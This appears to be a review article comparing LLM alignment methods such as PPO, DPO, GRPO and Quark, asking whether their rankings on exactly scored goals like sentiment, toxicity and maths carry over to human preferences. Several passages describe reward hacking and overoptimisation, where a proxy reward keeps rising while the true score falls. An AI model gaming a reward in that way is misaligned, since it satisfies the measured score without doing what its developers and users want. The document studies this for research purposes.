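# Do rankings of alignment methods on exactly measurable objectives predict their rankings on human preferences?

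## Alignment methods, exact objectives and human preferences

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent, but its answers may still be unhelpful, rude or wrong, so developers use procedures called alignment methods to shift its outputs towards a goal they choose. Dozens of these methods exist, and researchers often compare them on goals that a program can score, such as how positive a text sounds or whether a sum is correct.

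Many of the goals developers care about are preference goals, which depend on what people judge better. For example, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chat model, and asks which is better. Readers will differ, and no program can settle the question, whereas a question about who is president has a right answer. A goal is an exact objective if a fixed program or fixed model computes the score of any output.

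Suppose a laboratory has ten alignment methods and wants the one that will make its assistant most helpful. It can test all ten on a sentiment task, where a small classifier scores every output almost for free and the laboratory can repeat the test as often as it likes. Or it can pay people to compare the ten trained models' outputs in pairs. The laboratory would prefer the cheaper sentiment test, but it can trust the result only if the ranking of methods on sentiment carries over to helpfulness, and researchers disagree about when it does.

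### The objective that the methods share

The hope that a ranking will carry over is a reasonable one, because most of the methods aim at the same formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in its standard form:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

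Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $D$, $y$ is an output, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The policy $\pi$ is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good the output is, so the first term is the average reward of the model's outputs.

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from that start. KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when both models give the same probabilities, and it becomes large when the trained model puts much of its probability on outputs that the starting model rarely produces. The weight $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of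 text it was fitted to, and without a penalty the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The formula's optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ gives the better answer 73% of the probability, with a KL divergence of 0.11. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives that answer more than 99.99%, and the divergence rises to 0.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the starting model could already produce.

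Nothing in this restricts what $r$ may be. For an exact objective the developer plugs in the program. For a preference goal, Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the same formula with an "oracle" reward $r^*$ that reflects human preferences, and this is a quantity nobody can compute. Developers get round the difficulty by asking people to compare pairs of outputs and fitting a reward model, which gives each output a score, to the answers. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

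$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A one-point gap in reward then means that people choose the better output 73% of the time. The fitted model serves as a proxy for $r^*$ in training. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Switching from sentiment to helpfulness changes only the reward in the formal objective. If all the methods have the same optimum, they differ only in how close they get to it with a given amount of data and computing, so one might expect a method that optimises one reward well to do the same with another.

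In practice, Lambert reports, many developers of reasoning models removed the KL penalty because their training runs were longer and their rewards, which check answers, were less prone to overoptimisation (when a proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls). Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, also set the penalty to zero for the reinforcement learning methods in a comparison on school mathematics. Results from mathematics and chat can therefore differ in $\beta$ as well as in $r$.

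### The methods that recur

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People or stronger models write these answers. The method uses no reward, and most of the other methods start from the model it produces.

For each prompt, best-of-n draws $n$ outputs from the model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's parameters. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a larger $n$ raises both the score and the risk of reward hacking, in which outputs earn a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted.

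Expert iteration turns the same selection into training. The developer samples many outputs per prompt, keeps the best, fine-tunes the model on them and then repeats the cycle with the improved model. Lambert describes a single round of this under the name of rejection sampling, with 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt in successful versions. (Other writers use "rejection sampling" for best-of-n, so the term needs care.)

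Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model generates outputs, a reward function scores them, and a second network, the value function, predicts their reward. PPO then makes tokens more likely where the reward was higher than predicted and less likely where it was lower. It also clips its updates, so a token stops contributing to the step once its probability has moved past a set margin in the desired direction.

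Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, divides by the standard deviation and favours outputs with a result above zero. If every output in the group earns the same reward, that prompt provides no learning signal. This often happens with right-or-wrong rewards when the problems are far too easy or far too hard.

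Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution of the shared formula so that the reward becomes $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$:

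$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each update favours the preferred output over the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the current model orders wrongly.

Reward conditioning sorts sampled outputs into bands by reward, puts a marker for the band in front of each output, and trains the model to produce text that matches the marker. At test time, the user supplies the marker for the top band. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), a method proposed for removing unwanted properties from text, works this way.

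Alignment methods can train offline or online. Offline methods, such as supervised fine-tuning and the original form of DPO, use a fixed set of outputs. Online methods, such as PPO, GRPO, expert iteration and Quark, keep sampling new outputs from the current model. According to Song, an offline method may train on outputs that the model would seldom produce itself, while an online method takes more computation and can become unstable when the samples are poor. The division isn't fixed, since developers can also run DPO on fresh samples.

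Laboratories also rarely choose only one method. In recent recipes Lambert describes, developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, train several specialist models with reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into a single model. Comparing methods in isolation informs at most one stage of such a recipe.

### Goals that a program can score

The plainest exact objectives count things. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and Lu and colleagues measured repetition in a text $y$ as

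$$\text{rep-}n(y)=100\times\left(1-\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}\right)$$

They then combined three lengths into one reward, $\text{diversity}(y)=\prod_{n=2}^{4}\big(1-\text{rep-}n(y)/100\big)$, which runs from 0 to 1.

The line "the rain fell and the rain fell and the river rose" has ten two-word runs, of which six are different, so its rep-2 is 40. Six of its nine three-word runs are different (rep-3 is 33.3), as are six of its eight four-word runs (rep-4 is 25). Its diversity is $0.6 \times 0.667 \times 0.75 = 0.30$. Eleven different, unrelated words would score 1, the maximum. Anyone can reproduce these numbers, but they are very little help in judging which text is better to read.

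Lu and colleagues used classifiers to measure sentiment and toxicity. For sentiment, they used DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews to score each text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). For toxicity, they used Google's Perspective API, which defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score among them, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

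A toxicity classifier gives each text a definite score, so a method's success at raising or lowering that score can be measured exactly. But the score only approximates what people find toxic. A sentence that quotes an insult in order to condemn it may be scored as toxic, and a polite sentence with a cruel meaning may not. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier they used, a Google service, reflects some social biases and that their models inherit them, so they also asked people which of two texts was ruder. The two measures can disagree. On one set of prompts, the classifier ranked Quark ahead of PPO, while human raters named each the less toxic equally often. Strictly speaking, only a frozen copy of the classifier is an exact objective, because Google can update the service. The scores Lu and colleagues report apply to the version that ran from January to May 2022.

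Some rewards are simple rules. Lambert lists several that developers of reasoning models add to their main reward: a small bonus for putting the reasoning between the right markers, another for staying in one language, and a penalty for excessive length. Such rules are easy to compute and understand, but they rarely cover everything a developer wants.

Solving mathematics problems with checkable answers comes closer to a goal that matters in itself. Li's main test was GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with 1,319 test items, where a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. The score still depends heavily on how the program finds that answer. The three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, scored 62.9% when the program searched the text flexibly for the answer and 10.7% when it required the prescribed format. Both scores are exact,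 but a method can raise the stricter one by teaching the model to format its answers correctly, without improving its arithmetic.

The last type, the gold reward model, most closely imitates the structure of the human problem. The experimenter treats a fixed reward model as the truth and uses it both to label the training data in place of people and to grade the finished models. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, using a large reward model from Nvidia because human labellers are costly. They sampled several outputs for each of 120,000 prompts, labelled the one with the highest gold score as preferred and a random one as rejected, and used each method to train models towards the gold model's judgements.

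Sun and colleagues describe alignment as a chain from an ideal goal (a helpful, honest and harmless model) to a formalised goal that stands in for it, then to a trained model, and finally to evaluations. The gold model isolates the middle link, from formalised goal to trained model, and makes progress on it much easier to track. In an initial run, the gold score and the win rate (the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's output to that of a fixed comparison model, here the starting one) rose steadily during training, while MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, fluctuated too much to be informative. The setup therefore clearly measures how well a method optimises a stated judge, but not how well that judge represents people.

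Human evaluation also usually produces a win rate, with people as the judges. Song cites findings that agreement between raters is often too low on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits how much any method can learn from their labels. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers still use human feedback because some goals are hard to specify. For a household robot or a car in city traffic, for example, it is hard to define the reward function, and a carelessly written one invites reward hacking.

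### Three meanings of "the ranking transfers"

A claim that a ranking carries over from an exact objective to human preferences can mean three things. It can mean that the same method wins on both tests, which is what a laboratory needs if it will adopt one method and discard the rest. It can mean that the full order is the same, which matters for drawing up a shortlist. Or it can mean only that a broad contrast holds, for example that online methods beat offline ones on both tests, whatever the order within each group. This may be enough for a laboratory deciding whether to build the expensive infrastructure for online training.

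Sun and colleagues found that online training beat offline training wherever they ran the same method both ways against the gold model. With their largest model and best method, the win rate on unfamiliar prompts was 85.5% online and 81.0% offline. They warn that this advantage may not carry over when a developer has only a set of human comparisons and must first fit a new reward model, because their online training had access to the gold model itself.

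For agreement over the full order, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ methods and no ties, take the difference $d$ between each method's two ranks and compute

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The table shows how five invented methods rank on sentiment and with two invented panels of human judges.

| Method | Training | Sentiment rank | Panel 1 rank | $d^2$ | Panel 2 rank | $d^2$ |
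|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | online | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | online | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| C | online | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| D | offline | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | offline | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | | | | 4 | | 20 |

For panel 1, $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 4)/(5 \times 24) = 0.8$. This correlation is high, and all the online methods still rank above the offline ones, but the method that ranked first on the sentiment test did not rank first on human preferences. For panel 2, $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 20)/(5 \times 24) = 0$. The same method ranked first on both measures even though there is no overall rank correlation, and the offline methods now have a better average rank than the online ones, 2.5 against 3.3. So a paper that reports one kind of agreement has not established the others.

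High correlations are also more likely to arise by chance when few methods are compared. Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways, and 8 of those rankings have a correlation of 0.8 or more with any fixed ranking, so a correlation that high would occur by chance about once in 15 tries.

Li's results can be used to check the formula. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li compared five methods on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. From GSM8K to MATH, a variant of GRPO fell from first to fourth, and SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, rose from fifth to second. Supervised fine-tuning moved from second to first, one method stayed third, and the remaining one fell from fourth to fifth. The squared differences in rank are 9, 9, 1, 0 and 1, which sum to 20 and give the correlation of 0.0 that Li reports.

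The best and worst of the five methods were 19.3 percentage points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 apart on MATH. Ranks don't reflect the size of these gaps, so a difference of a tenth of a point counts as much as a difference of ten points. Because the MATH scores are so close, their order may be little more than noise, and we would expect a correlation near zero even if GSM8K had identified a real difference between the methods.

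## The view that exact objectives show which method optimises best

On this view, the laboratory with ten methods can trust its cheap test on exact objectives. An alignment method only has to move a model towards whatever goal the developer supplies, and choosing a good goal is a separate problem. If a method can't raise a score it can consult at every step, it is a weak optimiser, and there is little reason to expect it to do better when the goal is vaguer.

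### Separating the goal from the optimiser

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is an early statement of this division. It proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback (the "What?") and then training a policy to maximise it (the "How?"). One advantage it lists is that developers can plug a more capable learning agent into the same setup when one becomes available. This assumes that an agent which learns well on other tasks will also learn well here. According to the paper, researchers had developed such agents on games because an Atari game comes with a score, which makes it easy to see which changes to an algorithm help.

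Leike and colleagues thought some scores were unsuitable as goals. Their example was BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, which produces degenerate results when a system optimises it directly. Holders of this view see that as a criticism of the goal that has no bearing on how good the optimiser is.

The theoretical support for this view is that the methods share the same optimum. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that reaching it would take complete data coverage and infinite computation, so in practice the choice of loss function and training procedure affects the result. An exact objective lets a researcher measure that effect directly.

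A single win rate from human comparisons cannot isolate how well a method optimises. If an assistant trained with PPO loses to one trained with DPO, PPO may have optimised badly, or it may have optimised a poor reward model well. The raters may also have been inconsistent, or the test prompts may have been unlike the training prompts.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) raises a similar problem with automatic tests. It studies code verifiers, models that judge programs without running them. The natural test of a verifier, training another model with it and measuring the improvement, also depends on what that model could already do and on the optimisation process. Some models improve even under random rewards. Venkatkrishna and colleagues instead ran every candidate program against test cases, then gave the verifiers lists of two to five programs of which exactly one was fully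 correct.

Exact scores also make it practical to repeat evaluations many times. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation used synthetic settings because human evaluation is expensive and cannot provide timely scores during training. The paper also calls the difference between those settings and the real world an important concern. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares methods on mathematics benchmarks using 32 new answers per problem, and repeats its main comparison over three training runs. For the 500 problems of MATH-500 alone, this requires grading 48,000 answers per method.

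### One gold judge, nine configurations

Sun and colleagues make the same argument in their chain from ideal goal to evaluation. They object to the usual practice of training on one public dataset and testing on an unrelated benchmark, because nothing guarantees that satisfying the preferences in the dataset will raise the benchmark score. Using the same gold model for both the training preferences and the evaluation removes that gap. They add that any reasonable reward model could have served as the judge, since the experiment assumes that the judge is right. If so, the ranking of methods should not depend on the choice of judge. However, they used only one judge and left others to future work.

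Their framework also lets them change one design choice at a time. It takes DPO's implicit reward and trains the gap between two outputs to match the gap in a reward model's scores $r^\star$:

$$\mathbb{D}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\Big\|\;\eta\big(r^\star(x,y_1)-r^\star(x,y_2)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ is a measure of distance and $\eta$ sets the scale of the scores. This loss uses how much better one output is than another, whereas DPO uses only which one is better. The loss becomes DPO's when the distance is based on KL divergence and the score gap is infinite. It becomes RLOO when the distance is squared and the samples are fresh. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

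The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model on new prompts of the kind used in training. "Reward matching" is the loss above, and KTO learns from single outputs labelled good or bad.

| Method | Training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward matching, KL | online | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| RLOO | online | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| SimPO | offline | 71.6 | 79.6 |
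| DPO | offline | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Reward matching, KL, 4 outputs | offline | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Reward matching, KL, 2 outputs | offline | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| KTO | offline | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Reward matching, squared, 2 outputs | offline | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| Reward matching, squared, 4 outputs | offline | 60.1 | 76.1 |

The same method ranks first at both model sizes, and the ranking is fairly stable overall, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two sizes, although the larger models had only one run each. But RLOO drops from second to fifth, behind offline DPO and SimPO, and several of its runs on the large model crashed. So an online method can rank below an offline one even when it can query the exact objective.

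Much of the online advantage also disappeared when Sun and colleagues repeated offline training. They sampled new outputs from the improved model, had the gold model label them, and trained again. With the 70-billion-parameter model and the KL version of reward matching, three offline rounds gave win rates of 75.9%, 85.2% and 90.3%. Three online rounds gave 85.7%, 88.3% and 90.1%. (On unfamiliar prompts the online model still finished slightly ahead, 93.8% to 92.2%.)

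In a further experiment, the online methods used a reward model fitted to the labelled comparisons instead of the gold model. Their win rates fell to about 57% for the small model and 53% for the large one, below every offline method in the table. The learned reward kept rising while the gold score fell. Someone who holds this view can reply that the methods did optimise the reward they were given, and that the reward was flawed. That is fair, but a laboratory that has only human comparisons must choose a method for those conditions. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend online training where a strong reward model or an exact checker exists, and repeated offline training where human labelling is plentiful.

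Using a learned reward doesn't always reverse the ranking of methods. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that online training reached higher peak performance than offline training on four datasets, and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Both kinds of training used a proxy, and a separate "golden" preference model graded the results.

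### Carrying a lesson from a toy task to a language model

Tajwar and colleagues used a toy problem with an exactly known reward to study how often a method should draw new samples from the current model, then tested whether the finding held in more realistic settings. In the toy problem, each prompt was one token and each response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. One reward was highest for responses the starting model rarely gave, and another was highest for responses it already favoured. Frequent sampling helped with both, but infrequent sampling did much more harm with the first.

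They then trained language models on response length. One task rewarded the shortest responses, which the starting model seldom produced, and another rewarded responses near the average length. They trained PPO against a learned reward model and tracked the actual lengths. Fresh samples clearly helped on the first task and made almost no difference on the second. They also tested AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks, where a gold reward model of human preferences labelled and graded the outputs. Fresh samples raised gold scores for both reinforcement learning methods they tried there.

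The lesson carried over, but it depended on where the reward peaked. A laboratory that had run only the average-length task would have concluded that frequent sampling wasn't worthwhile, which was wrong for AlpacaFarm. An exact objective is therefore a better guide when its best outputs are about as unusual for the starting model as the outputs people prefer. Tajwar and colleagues expect preferred outputs to be fairly unusual, because preference labels tend to favour much longer responses. Whether a sentiment task resembles this would depend on how often the starting model already writes positive text.

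### Mathematics and open-ended instructions side by side

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with DPO and GRPO on a task that a program can check and on one that it can't. They also varied how often they copied the latest parameters to the version of the model that generates the training outputs. They did this after every training step in online DPO and GRPO, after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online DPO, and never in offline DPO.

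The checkable task used NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems with reference answers. A program marked each answer right or wrong, and DPO training used pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The open-ended task used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the outputs, and DPO training used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

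The table puts the two sets of results together. The first three columns give accuracy on mathematics problems. The others give scores on AlpacaEval (a win rate adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended instructions, with either GPT-4 or the later GPT-4o as the judge. (Two column headings in the published table appear to be swapped. The order here agrees with the paper's own later results.)

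| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
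| Semi-online DPO, 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO scores lowest of the trained models in every column. Its shortfall is also fairly consistent. In six of the seven columns it achieved between 44% and 56% of online DPO's improvement over the starting model, and in the other, AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, it achieved 24%. The AMC23 results are noisy, with reported errors of 4 to 7 points, but on NuminaMath the errors are about half a point and every other method beats offline DPO by at least 2.4 points. Anyone who had used the mathematics results to decide whether to build online or semi-online training would have made the right choice for these chat benchmarks.

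Math500 does not clearly rank the leading methods, which all score within 1.7 points of each other, with standard errors of just over a point. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as judge, online DPO beats GRPO by 7.9 points, with standard errors of about one point. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, GRPO beats online DPO by 3.9 points, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. The Math500 scores therefore did not predict the gap between these two methods, and which one leads depends on the benchmark and the judge.

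Four configurations appear in both halves of the table: offline DPO, semi-online DPO at 10 steps, online DPO and GRPO. Rank correlations between each mathematics column and each open-ended column range from 0.4 to 1.0. Without offline DPO, they range from −0.5 to 1.0, so much of the agreement comes from offline DPO consistently ranking last. With only four methods, a correlation of 0.8 or more would arise by chance one time in six.

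The methods also did not carry over unchanged from mathematics to open-ended instructions. Semi-online DPO at 100 steps won on Math500, but Lanchantin and colleagues found it too unstable for open-ended instructions with their settings. Among other differences in those settings, DPO's KL weight $\beta$ was 0.1 on mathematics and 0.01 on instructions, and only the mathematics runs updated the reference model during online and semi-online training. The typical failures differed too. On mathematics, online DPO's answers could shrink until accuracy fell if the reference model was not updated. On open-ended instructions, outputs grew longer because the reward model tended to give longer outputs higher scores.

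The trained models transferred poorly between tasks. Online DPO on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval score, with GPT-4o as judge, only from 32.0 to 36.2, and online DPO on instructions alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both rewards gave 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on Math500. A method can therefore suit both tasks even though a model trained on one improves little or gets worse on the other.

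Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, also found that offline training did worse than online training on both kinds of task. On instructions, online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. Liu and colleagues then modified the offline versions. They regularly replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, and clipped each token's probability ratio before it entered the loss. With the same offline data, the modified methods matched online training. On mathematics, GRPO did significantly worse when it drew new samples only every 64 steps, and the same changes restored it to 59.3% on MATH500, equal to the online run.

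The same repair worked on both tasks, which supports the view that exact objectives reveal something general about optimisation. It still needed adjusting for each task, because replacing the reference model at every step worked for instructions but made training on mathematics collapse. It also worked less well on offline outputs to which the starting model assigned low probability. Offline training therefore ranked last because of the particular loss functions and data used, and a new variant can change that ranking. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that online training was critical for small code verifiers but less important for larger ones. At 14 billion parameters, offline DPO was competitive with GRPO while using less than a fifth of the compute.

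The leading methods rank differently in other chat experiments. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, also trained models on WildChat prompts, but with a different reward model and usually after supervised fine-tuning. GRPO scored about 5 points higher on average than DPO trained on pairs sampled from the model itself, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO did slightly better on most measures. If the order of DPO and GRPO changes between two chat experiments, a mathematics test can't predict their order for chat in general.

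People did not rank the methods in any of these comparisons. Lanchantin and colleagues used a learned reward model for training and language models for judging, and they describe their benchmarks as highly correlated with user preferences. How well such judges can substitute for people is a separate question. They also suspect that both benchmarks contain some mathematics and coding prompts. If so, part of the agreement between the two halves of the table may come from shared content.

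Mathematics is also a much more complex exact objective than sentiment or repetition. A model can make a text sound more positive by changing a few words, but to solve a competition problem it usually has to get a chain of reasoning right. So even if methods consistently ranked the same on mathematics as on chat, their ranking on sentiment might not match their ranking on chat.

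## The view that success on simple text properties misleads

On this view, a laboratory that ranks methods on toxicity, sentiment or repetition may choose one that works badly for instruction following. The clearest case is Quark, the reward-conditioning method of Lu and colleagues. In 2022, it beat PPO on toxicity and sentiment. In 2023, another group tested it on instruction following and found that PPO improved the model substantially but Quark did not improve it.

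### How Quark works

Lu and colleagues begin with a pool of scored outputs from a pretrained model. Quark then repeats three steps:

1. Sort the pool by reward and cut it into equal bands, or quantiles (five for toxicity and sentiment, eight for repetition). Each band gets its own reward token, a new symbol in the model's vocabulary.
2. Train the model on outputs from every band, with the band's token in front of the prompt.
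3. Put the top band's token in front of each prompt, sample new outputs, score them and add them to the pool.

The training step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x,r_k)\big)\Big]$$

where $D^k$ is band $k$, $r_k$ is its token, $p_0$ is the starting model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The first term is ordinary next-token prediction. The second is a KL penalty, computed at every token and in the opposite direction from the one in the shared formula.

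The reward does not appear in this loss. It only determines which band an output belongs to, so the model learns that one output is better than another but not by how much. Quark therefore does not maximise the shared formula, and the argument that alignment methods have the same optimum does not apply to it.

If the model learned the first round perfectly, its outputs with the top token in front would resemble the best fifth of its original outputs. The next round samples from this improved model and sorts again, so an output must score higher to reach the top band. Quark doesn't need a value function or PPO's clipping settings, which was much of its appeal.

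### The 2022 results on GPT-2

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In the toxicity experiments, they trained the model on prompts that tend to draw offensive continuations, then tested it on both that kind of prompt and creative-writing prompts. In the sentiment experiments, they gave the model prompts with one sentiment and asked for continuations with the opposite sentiment.

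| Measure | Starting model | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average maximum toxicity, prompts like those in training | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Average maximum toxicity, creative-writing prompts | 0.572 | 0.234 | 0.193 |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts (goal: more) | 0.0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Positive continuations of positive prompts (goal: fewer) | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

Quark leads in every row. Its text also stayed closer to ordinary English. On the first set of toxicity prompts, its perplexity was 12.5, compared with 14.3 for PPO. Perplexity here measures how unlikely the text is under a larger version of GPT-2, so lower is better.

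In the repetition experiment, Lu and colleagues compared Quark with ordinary fine-tuning, a contrastive method called SimCTG, and unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens such as repeats. They also combined Quark with unlikelihood training, but they did not test PPO. The diversity score is the exact objective, and the last column shows people's average rating of the text on a five-point scale.

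| Method | Diversity score | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quark with unlikelihood | 0.67 | 3.87 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.61 | 3.00 |
| Quark | 0.35 | 2.77 |
| SimCTG | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.04 | 1.96 |

The two columns rank the methods in the same order, a rank correlation of 1, which would happen by chance once in 120 tries. So here an exact objective did predict human ratings of overall quality. But the repetition was extreme. In one sample, the ordinary model wrote that the same officer was promoted to lieutenant colonel in every year from 1951 to 1963. Text like that is bad by almost any standard, so a method that removes the repetition will please readers whatever else they care about. Most modern assistants don't have a fault this large that a simple metric could detect.

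On toxicity and sentiment, people mostly agreed with the classifiers, apart from the tie on the first set of toxicity prompts. On creative-writing prompts, raters called Quark's text less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO's in 8%. When the goal was negative sentiment, they found Quark's text more negative 37% of the time and PPO's 21%. They also more often found Quark's text fluent and relevant to the prompt. But the raters judged only the property the models were trained on and basic text quality, not whether an answer was helpful. Lu and colleagues left rewards based on human preferences to future work.

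Quark's lead over PPO was also modest, at 0.022 in maximum toxicity, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat their training runs enough times to give confidence intervals. They wrote the PPO baseline themselves and searched over several settings for Quark, and a difference that small could easily depend on such choices.

### Quark on instructions

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared Quark with PPO and several other methods at following instructions. The starting model was LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. Language models that imitated crowd workers supplied the preferences, and Quark and PPO both trained against a reward model fitted to those preferences. The simulated judges then compared each trained model with Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

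They also tried binary reward conditioning, a simpler method related to Quark that uses only two tokens, one for preferred outputs and one for rejected ones. It uses no reward model and samples no new outputs during training.

| Method | Simulated win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning (the starting point) | 36.7 |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred outputs | 36.6 |
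| Quark | 35.6 |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. PPO's lead of 11.2 points over Quark is far too large to be sampling noise in the evaluation. The gap between Quark and plain fine-tuning could easily be noise, so we can conclude that Quark failed to help but not that it did harm. Binary reward conditioning scored 4.3 points below plain fine-tuning, which is just under two standard errors of the difference, so it may have made the model slightly worse.

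Dubois and colleagues concluded that other baselines "validated on simpler tasks fall short in comparison" with PPO, and that researchers should test such methods on real instruction following. A laboratory relying on the 2022 toxicity and sentiment results would have picked Quark over PPO and gained nothing from the extra training.

### Whether this is a clean reversal

AlpacaFarm tested a modified version of the Quark method that won in 2022. Dubois and colleagues trained only on the top band of outputs, because this did better in their preliminary tests. Every training example carried the same token, so the token gave the model no information. The method therefore amounts to repeated fine-tuning on high-scoring samples with a KL penalty, which is closer to expert iteration than to reward conditioning.

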